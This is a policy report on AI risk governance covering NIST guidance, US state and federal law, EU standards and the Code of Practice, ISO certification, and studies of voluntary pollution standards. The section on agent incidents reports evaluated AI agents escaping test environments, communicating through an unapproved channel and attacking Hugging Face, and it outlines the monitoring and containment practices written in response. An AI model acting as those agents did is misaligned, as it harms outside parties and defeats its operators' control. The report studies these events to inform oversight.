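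The draft goes further than the Profile on halting or delaying a model. A developer that relies on keeping a model confidential and learns of an increased risk of theft should adjust or halt development until that risk is under control. If the developer cannot adequately manage the risk of misuse, it should determine whether to modify or delay the release. An appendix adds that delaying a model's development may be appropriate if no practical safeguard is sufficient.

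Developers still have a lot of freedom. NIST offers its practices as examples, and organizations choose methods they "deem appropriate and proportionate". They can use other practices and document why these work at least as well. The main text contains no fixed threshold for a model's capabilities.

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, commented on NIST's first draft. They asked NIST to add capability thresholds, which tie particular abilities to the precautions a developer must have in place. They argued that developers should not decide on release by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe. Preferring capability thresholds seems right to me in practice only if abilities are easier to measure than risks.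 They usually are, because an evaluator can test whether novices complete a laboratory task, but nobody can reliably estimate how often terrorists will try.

Schuett and colleagues also asked NIST to recommend *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models that met the measurable parts of the definition, but thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. Because of that uncertainty, they advised NIST to leave some ambiguity about which models the guidance covers.

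In March 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised several improvements in the draft but listed five further changes, starting with risk thresholds. By then the draft had lost one of its legal foundations, Executive Order 14110. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of comments on 15 March 2025, and the guidance apparently remains a draft.

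### Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure

NIST's next large document on AI risk was the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), usually called the Cyber AI Profile, which it released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, whereas the Generative AI Profile applies the AI RMF. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, it was NIST's first comprehensive attempt to build AI into the Cybersecurity Framework, which companies already use widely.

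The draft covers both protecting AI systems and using AI for defense. According to Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*, its recommendations to organizations include adding attacks such as data poisoning (planting bad examples in a model's training data) to their risk assessments, reviewing their risk tolerance more often as AI changes, and setting up dedicated lines of communication about AI risks.

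NIST received more than 1,400 comments on its Cyber AI Profile and held a workshop in January (NIST, 2026). Participants wanted practical guidance that builds on what their security teams already do, and in April 2026 the agency was still working through their suggestions. The profile should be useful to a bank that installs a chatbot, but it is less relevant to whether a developer should release a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks.

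The April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure, which includes services such as electricity and water, outlines guidance that NIST proposes to write. A power company cannot yet apply the note as it could a finished profile.

### When an agent causes the incident

NIST AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. A new kind of accident in July 2026 showed how large that gap was. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

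Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed escapes from test environments that summer.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. The work had begun before July. ExecutiveGov traces it to the AI Action Plan of 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026.

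NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The harm need not involve hacking, so an agent that made an unauthorized payment could also cause a control incident.

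The agencies group the ten practices into five phases. The steps in the last column come partly from the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

| Phase | Key practices | Example of a recommended step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organization and its staff | Let agents reach only approved network addresses |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors | Plant "canaries", traps that reveal an agent outside its boundary |
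| Respond | Keeping and analyzing evidence; shutting down undesired activity | Pause similar agents as well as the affected ones |
| Recover | Verifying containment before agents resume work | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public | Tell the Center and the NSA about near misses |

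Some of the advice closely fits the July incident. The agencies recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, and they tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings.

The agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, as Johnson notes. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely on AI monitors almost entirely because their tests generate so much data. People can't read all of it, but they could check random samples and the cases that the monitors flag. This would be slower and more expensive than the current practice but seems feasible.

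In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argues that the agencies wrote for the wrong readers. By the article's count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The practices tell developers to notify victims and share evidence with them, but they offer much less to a company that wants to prepare for somebody else's agent.

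The definition of a control incident also excludes actions that an attacker causes by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, because existing cybersecurity guidance covers attackers. However, a victim may not know for weeks whether an attacker caused the incident.

MeriTalk reports that NIST has a road map for updating its main incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part on AI misuse and malfunction. The road map has no deadlines.

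### Thresholds, tests and stopping

A frontier developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which abilities call for extra precautions, how to test for them and when to stop. Developers address these questions in their own documents, which they call safety frameworks. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and the table uses the April 2025 version.

| Document | Capability thresholds | Tests | Conditions for stopping |
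| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI Profile (2024) | The developer sets its own | The developer writes its own test plan | The developer plans to halt if risk is "unacceptable" |
| Draft misuse guidance (2025) | None in the main text | Recommended before release, with a choice of methods | Halt development if the risk of theft is too high; consider delaying release if the risk of misuse is too high |
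| Incident practices (2026) | None | Drills, and attempts to defeat the controls | Shut down affected agents; restart after verifying containment |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels, which OpenAI defines in words | OpenAI commits itself to testing for them | No release at "High" without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |

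All three government documents are voluntary, and they leave the hardest judgments to the developer. The incident practices have the clearest condition for stopping, but it applies after an agent has misbehaved. A developer could meet it and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

OpenAI's framework is more specific. A model reaches "High" for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. In the experiment with the novices, OpenAI would still have to judge whether a rise from 20 successes to 35 counts as meaningful. If OpenAI decides the rise is meaningful, it has already committed to having sufficient safeguards before release.

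The commitment has weaknesses because OpenAI judges its own product and can rewrite the framework. The 2025 version also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception could matter a lot, since a developer would most want to lower its standards when facing competition.

Researchers at UC Berkeley have tried to make the AI RMF more precise with a profile for general-purpose AI, first published in 2023, that uses NIST's subcategories. Under Map 1.5, they advise developers to set risk thresholds that rule out unacceptable outcomes. Under Manage 1.1, they tie the decision to proceed to a short list of priority steps, including adversarial testing. Their profile is as voluntary as NIST's, but it shows that the framework's structure can accommodate stricter guidance.

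The main argument for NIST's approach is that flexible guidance lasts longer. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how developers carry out the incident practices. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to NIST RFI* (2024) similarly advised that evaluation guidelines should focus on desired outcomes rather than specific technical methods. Schuett and colleagues suggested that the misuse guidance might cover any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But if training methods improve, a developer could build an equally dangerous model that falls below that threshold.

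This is a good argument against fixing a test or an amount of computing, but a much weaker one against setting a threshold that describes an outcome. The threshold "a novice can make a known pathogen with the model's help" will mean roughly the same thing in 2030 as it does now, even if evaluators have replaced every test they use to check it. NIST could publish such thresholds and leave the choice of tests open, but it would then be deciding how much risk the public should bear, which it has so far left to each organization.

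## How voluntary standards acquire legal force

A voluntary standard gains legal force when somebody with legal power refers to it. A legislature can excuse companies that follow the standard, a government can refuse to buy from companies that don't, and a judge can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### The Cybersecurity Framework as a precedent

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework went through this process first. President Obama ordered it in 2013, mainly for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and NIST published it in February 2014. Like the AI RMF, it lists outcomes under a few broad functions, and at first nobody had to use it.

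In May 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 made NIST's Cybersecurity Framework binding on federal agencies. Each agency head had to use it to manage cybersecurity risk and report on this within 90 days to the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security. The order did not impose these requirements on private companies.

States then gave companies a reason to adopt NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company has a defense against certain lawsuits over a data breach if its written cybersecurity program reasonably conforms to the NIST framework or another on the statute's list. The company has to prove this from its own policies and records. Ohio expects less of a small company with no sensitive data than of a large one with medical files. Utah passed a similar defense in 2021. Connecticut passed a law the same year that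 protects such companies only from punitive damages.

Colorado cited the AI RMF in state law in May 2024, 16 months after NIST published it, but repealed the citation two years later.

### Five routes in American law

| Route | Who has to do what | Accepted proof | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense in a statute | An accused company shows that it followed a framework and, usually, found the violation itself | The company's own records | In force in Texas; repealed in Colorado before it took effect |
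| Duty to explain | A large frontier developer publishes how it uses standards | The published document, which must not mislead | In force in California |
| Government purchasing | A supplier meets a standard named in its contract | A self-assessment or an outside assessor's certificate | Established for cybersecurity; Congress has ordered a framework for AI that the Pentagon buys |
| Regulators' enforcement | A company keeps its public promises and avoids unfair practices | A comparison of its promises with its conduct | Available under general consumer law |
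| Negligence lawsuits | Everyone takes reasonable care | Expert testimony, which may cite standards | Available under general state law |

### Colorado's defense and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, covered AI systems that make or help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or medical care. It required companies that used these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

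Under the act, a Denver landlord with 200 employees that screened tenants with such software would have needed a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. Reasonableness also depended on the landlord's size, its use of the software and the sensitivity of its data. The landlord didn't have to follow any particular one of these frameworks, but the attorney general could compare its program with them.

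The AI RMF was also part of a legal defense. If the software rejected disabled applicants unusually often and the attorney general sued, the landlord could escape liability by proving that it had discovered and fixed the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with the AI RMF or another recognized framework. A landlord that learned of the problem from a newspaper could not use this defense, however good its risk program was.

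Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes the second test as following a framework "such as the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001", but the statute joins those two documents with "and". Under a literal reading, the landlord had to follow both, unless it used another framework that was at least as strict as the act or that the attorney general had designated.

It was also unclear how anyone could be "in compliance with" the AI RMF, since organizations choose which parts of it to apply. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, wrote in 2016 that there was really no such thing as complying with the Cybersecurity Framework, which had the same problem. Colorado's attorney general could have settled the question for the AI RMF by rule.

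Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. The state postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the act. The bill had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

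The new law mentions neither NIST nor ISO and gives the landlord no credit for following the AI RMF. For decisions from 1 January 2027, the landlord must tell applicants that it uses the software, explain any rejection within 30 days, and offer a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation.

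Colorado removed the defense when it stopped requiring companies to run a program against discrimination. Without that duty, the state doesn't need a framework for judging those programs. Other anti-discrimination law still applies to the landlord, and the new act provides that compliance with the act is no defense under any other law.

Even the January date is uncertain. According to Jones Walker, a court order requested by both sides bars the attorney general from enforcing the old act or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also protects companies from later enforcement over violations during that period. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to file its request, and the state had not adopted them by late October.

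### What Texas excuses

Texas's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans a short list of practices, including developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. The penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000.

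A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The act also presumes that every defendant took reasonable care unless the attorney general proves otherwise.

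This defense probably gives companies little reason to adopt NIST's guidance. If the landlord operated in Texas and its software happened to reject disabled applicants more often, the landlord would not have broken this law, because unequal results alone do not prove intent. A company that did intend to discriminate would usually know that without an internal review, although a review might catch a rogue employee.

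The choice of document is also odd, because the Texas law covers all kinds of AI but the Profile deals with generative models. Tenant-screening software may only produce a score, so the landlord would do better to follow the AI RMF and cite it as "another" recognized framework.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of critical infrastructure facilities controlled by AI to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider the AI RMF or a similar framework, but operators don't have to adopt one.

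### California's duty to explain

Of these laws, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the most relevant to frontier models. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill.

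The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Each must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters. One is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the use of outside evaluators.

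SB 53 doesn't name any standards or say how many a developer must incorporate. A developer could probably write that it follows the AI RMF's Govern function and little else, as long as this was true. But the law also requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer promises in that framework to follow a voluntary NIST practice before every release, the promise becomes a legal duty, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

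The accepted proof is mostly the developer's own documents. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and it protects employees who report problems. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of that requirement among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Without an auditor, the state may learn of a false statement only if an employee reports it or something goes wrong.

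A federal guideline can also become binding under SB 53 if a developer opts in. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent or stricter, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead. If the developer then fails to meet the document's standards, it violates California law, even if the agency that wrote the document called it voluntary. The incident practices that NIST and two other agencies published in October 2026 are an obvious candidate, but they would qualify only if their advice on reporting was at least as strict as California's rules.

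### Purchasing, regulators and courts

A government can impose a standard on its suppliers without imposing it on everyone. Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that hold certain sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements from another NIST publication, SP 800-171. For years, contractors mostly assessed their own compliance. In November 2025, the Pentagon began to phase in a program that requires many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor.

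The government can sue a supplier that obtains money by deceiving it with false assurances. In 2025 Raytheon and another company agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements, including SP 800-171, on defense contracts.

Congress has directed the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys. The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance for this framework because the Pentagon has so often required NIST's cybersecurity standards. A developer that wants defense contracts might then have to follow guidance that remains voluntary for other developers.

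Regulators can use a standard even if no statute names it. The FTC, for example, can act against companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices. If a company advertises that it follows the AI RMF but doesn't, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the company's records and treat the claim as deceptive. If the company promised nothing, the FTC has to show that its conduct was unfair, and a published standard can help show what the company might reasonably have done.

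A standard can also help a regulator write an order that survives in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order demanded a reasonable security program without specifying what that meant. The FTC could avoid this problem by citing a detailed standard. The AI RMF would help less, since it also leaves most of the details to the organization using it.

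The last route is an ordinary negligence lawsuit. Suppose the hospital from earlier in this report lets its software sort every message without comparing error rates by language, and a Spanish-speaking patient dies after the software labels an urgent message routine. The family sues, and its expert witness points out that NIST advises organizations to evaluate bias and suggests measuring accuracy separately for different segments of the data. The hospital replies that this advice is voluntary. Both statements are true, and the jury has to decide whether a reasonable hospital would have made the comparison.

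American courts have long treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A hospital sued over its use of AI could therefore lose even if it had followed the AI RMF, or win without having followed it.

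Negligence law covers far more organizations than the state AI statutes do, but it is less predictable, because a company learns what the law required only after someone has been hurt and a court has ruled. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks that NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile could become a benchmark for plaintiffs as well as regulators. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in that forecast, but the history of the Cybersecurity Framework makes it plausible.

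### Federal preemption of state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress could use this power, called preemption, to cancel much of what the states have done on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI laws.

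The Trump administration has meanwhile tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its main measures. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's 2024 act where they conflict. The advocacy group EPIC replies that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law.

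These measures can influence states without preempting any state law. Colorado replaced its act while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it, before any court had ruled. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a law much like SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state senate's majority leader the bill was "unfixable", and that the bill died after passing a House committee without dissent. Federal funding can also influence states. When Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he attached a statement saying that state agencies would have to act to protect their federal funding if federal law came to forbid state enforcement of AI rules.

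The bills in Congress have become narrower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

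Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53. It is unclear whether the word "new" would spare a law already in force. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. But it may be hard to tell which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required audits and allowed 30 days to report an incident, while California's required no audits but allowed only 15 days. A court might have to compare the laws provision by provision.

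Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

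Opponents of a freeze say it would leave states unable to respond to new dangers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate at which Fiefia said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The industry group's president, Matt Schruers, argued there that differing state rules burden small businesses most. His argument is good for laws like Colorado's, which cover landlords and employers, but much weaker for SB 53, whose main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million.

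Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that voters gave Congress a mandate to act on AI but that states may move faster. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed, its exceptions would leave generally applicable law and states' own purchasing rules in place, so a family could still cite the AI RMF in a negligence lawsuit.

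### How a European standard gains legal effect

The European Union planned from the start for standards to support its AI Act of 2024. The act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that triages patients in emergency care. The developer of such software must manage its risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and make the system appropriately accurate and robust. The act doesn't say how accurate the software must be or how to test it. A harmonised standard is supposed to supply those details, and it gains legal effect in six steps.

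1. The European Commission writes a formal request that lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. It made its first request for the AI Act in May 2023, before the act was final, and asked for standards in ten areas.
2. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, accept the request. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.
3. Experts whom national standards bodies nominate write a draft and try to reach consensus on it.
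4. The national bodies consult the public, send in comments and vote. The experts revise the draft.
5. The Commission checks whether the finished standard really covers the act's requirements. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A developer that follows the cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption isn't immunity, because an authority can still investigate the triage software and show that it breaks the law.

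For some systems, whether the developer follows the standard also determines who checks its work. Most developers of high-risk systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, assess their own compliance. The developer of a high-risk biometric system, such as one that recognizes faces, may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs an independent assessor, which the act calls a notified body.

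If a standards body refuses the European Commission's request for a standard, misses the deadline or delivers an inadequate one, the Commission can write a substitute itself, which the EU AI Act calls "common specifications". AI systems that meet these specifications are presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, as they would be if they met a harmonised standard.

### Why the standards are late

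JTC 21 was supposed to finish by the end of April 2025, but no draft reached public consultation until 30 October 2025. That draft covered how a developer should manage quality.

The timetable was too short to begin with. A European standard often takes about three years, but the Commission allowed two, and legislators were still negotiating the law. Volunteers do most of the drafting, and they need broad agreement among countries and companies with different interests.

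The subject was new to standards committees. They have long experience with hazards such as electric shock, where they can measure a current and set a limit, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, which no instrument measures. JTC 21 could not simply copy international standards either, because many of them address risks to an organization's own goals, while the act addresses risks to the public.

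In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work, hoping to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. They let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed a draft to skip the final vote if it did well in the public consultation. These measures weakened the wider membership's check on the standards, even though CEN and CENELEC justify their authority by consensus.

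The delay then led lawmakers to change the law. The rules for high-risk systems in the act's list of sensitive uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules until it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or until fixed final dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred certainty, and in 2026 they settled on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

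Companies had a fair complaint, since a compliance program built before the standard was finished might not meet it. But the people the act was meant to protect will wait 16 months longer for the rules on sensitive uses and a year longer for the rules on products. The Commission could have used common specifications instead, although writing them would also have taken time and much of the same expertise.

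### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The high-risk rules depend on how people use a system, so the EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. Those rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, long before any harmonised standard for such models could be ready. The act therefore provides for a temporary substitute, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts led about a thousand participants in drafting the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

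The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. A developer that signs this chapter agrees to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. NIST left loss of control out of its Generative AI Profile. The developer also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model and normally brings in independent evaluators.

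Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can rely on it to demonstrate compliance but, unlike a developer that follows a harmonised standard, gains no formal presumption of conformity. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. From August 2026 the Commission could fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

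The Code requires developers to write down their criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead only if the model meets them. Unlike NIST, it names the risks developers must consider, but each developer proposes its own limit. The AI Office can challenge a limit that looks too generous, but NIST has no such power.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Companies often present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that their AI is trustworthy. The standard, published in December 2023, describes a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organization uses to run its AI work. Under it, the organization sets objectives, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

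To obtain a certificate, an organization hires a certification body, whose auditors first read the organization's documents and then check, through interviews and samples of records, whether it does what the documents say. The auditors normally return every year for a shorter audit, and a full renewal follows after three years. The certificate covers only the scope written on it, which may be one product or one department.

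The auditors do not test the model. In the hospital's case, they might confirm that the hospital has a procedure for measuring errors, that it followed the procedure and that a manager read the results. They would not decide whether missing 15% of urgent Spanish messages is acceptable. A frontier developer could likewise hold a certificate while its newest model gave useful advice on making a pathogen, if the developer had a process for assessing such risks and followed it. The certificate Anthropic obtained in January 2025 is evidence about its procedures, but it is little evidence about the dangers of any Claude model.

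The certificate still has some value because an outsider has at least looked at the organization's records, which nobody does when a company announces that it uses the AI RMF. But it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard for quality management because the act focuses on each system's compliance with the law, and an organization can meet its own objectives without ensuring that compliance.

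### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The main objection to all these arrangements is that they move political decisions to unelected people. The AI Act requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not specify a level. If JTC 21 put a number in its standard, a private committee would have made the decision for 450 million people, whereas if it described only a procedure, each developer would decide for itself.

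Participation is also unequal. A large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for three years, which a patients' group usually can't afford. Citizens may also have to pay to read the finished standard, because standards bodies sell their documents. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest in access to harmonised standards can override the bodies' commercial interests, since those standards form part of EU law.

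NIST is a public agency and publishes its documents for free, but when a law refers to the latest version of one, a revision by NIST can change how the law applies. Colorado's 2024 act referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, and Texas's law refers to the Generative AI Profile in the same way. Had Colorado's act survived, the AI RMF revision that the White House ordered in 2025 could have changed how the state judged programs to prevent discrimination, without a vote by any Colorado legislator.

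Defenders reply that legislators cannot write the technical detail themselves. Few members of a parliament could say how many test messages a hospital needs, and any number they put in a statute might be outdated before they voted again. For decades, legislatures have relied on outside standards for electrical wiring and medical equipment. They also keep final authority. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard or withdraw the citation later, and Colorado removed the AI RMF from its law in a single session.

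The Commission has the final say on a standard, but rejecting one that is already two years late would leave companies with nothing to follow, so it has a strong reason to accept a mediocre one. When JTC 21 fell behind, the EU's legislators postponed their own law, but they refused to let the start of the rules depend on when the standards were ready.

The reply works well for methods of measurement and badly for the amount of harm the public should tolerate. Legislators can separate these two questions, and SB 53 partly does so. It sets a severity threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the risk need only be "foreseeable and material", so the developer still decides what probability is too high. For the hospital's software, a legislature could require that no language group be worse off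 than it was with human staff, and a standards body could then work out how many messages in each language the hospital has to test.

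## Whether voluntary standards change what companies do

In most places, no law requires or rewards the use of the AI RMF, so its effect depends largely on what organizations do voluntarily. Some of the best evidence on whether voluntary standards change what companies do comes from studies of pollution. Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports of toxic emissions from American factories, and researchers have used them to compare companies that adopted a voluntary standard with companies that didn't.

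### A standard that companies graded themselves

The share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the chemical industry rose from 40% to 58% during the 1980s, the decade in which a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. In October 1989, the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

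Like the AI RMF, Responsible Care let its users set their own targets. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. As King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could meet that requirement with a program to use less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

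King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, by a small but statistically significant gap of about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. The gap was no longer significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relied on few cases because few firms joined or left after 1990. The study is stronger evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

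The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about two among members, possibly because public pressure shifted to the companies outside the program.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found a worse outcome in a study of 3,278 plants with data up to 2001. After correcting for differences between firms that join and those that don't, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

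Responsible Care may have done better on safety than on emissions. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants. Members may have had more reason to follow the safety codes, because a company loses its own workers and equipment when a plant explodes, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbors.

### A standard that outsiders audit

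ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. Outside auditors usually check a plant's management system every year, but the standard sets no limit on emissions.

*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analyzed more than 3,000 facilities classified as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's past emissions and violations.

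In a companion paper, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash also measured compliance with clean air rules at 3,709 facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time in 2000 and 2001, and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for the kinds of plant that seek certification, the researchers estimated that certification reduced noncompliance by about 25 days a year.

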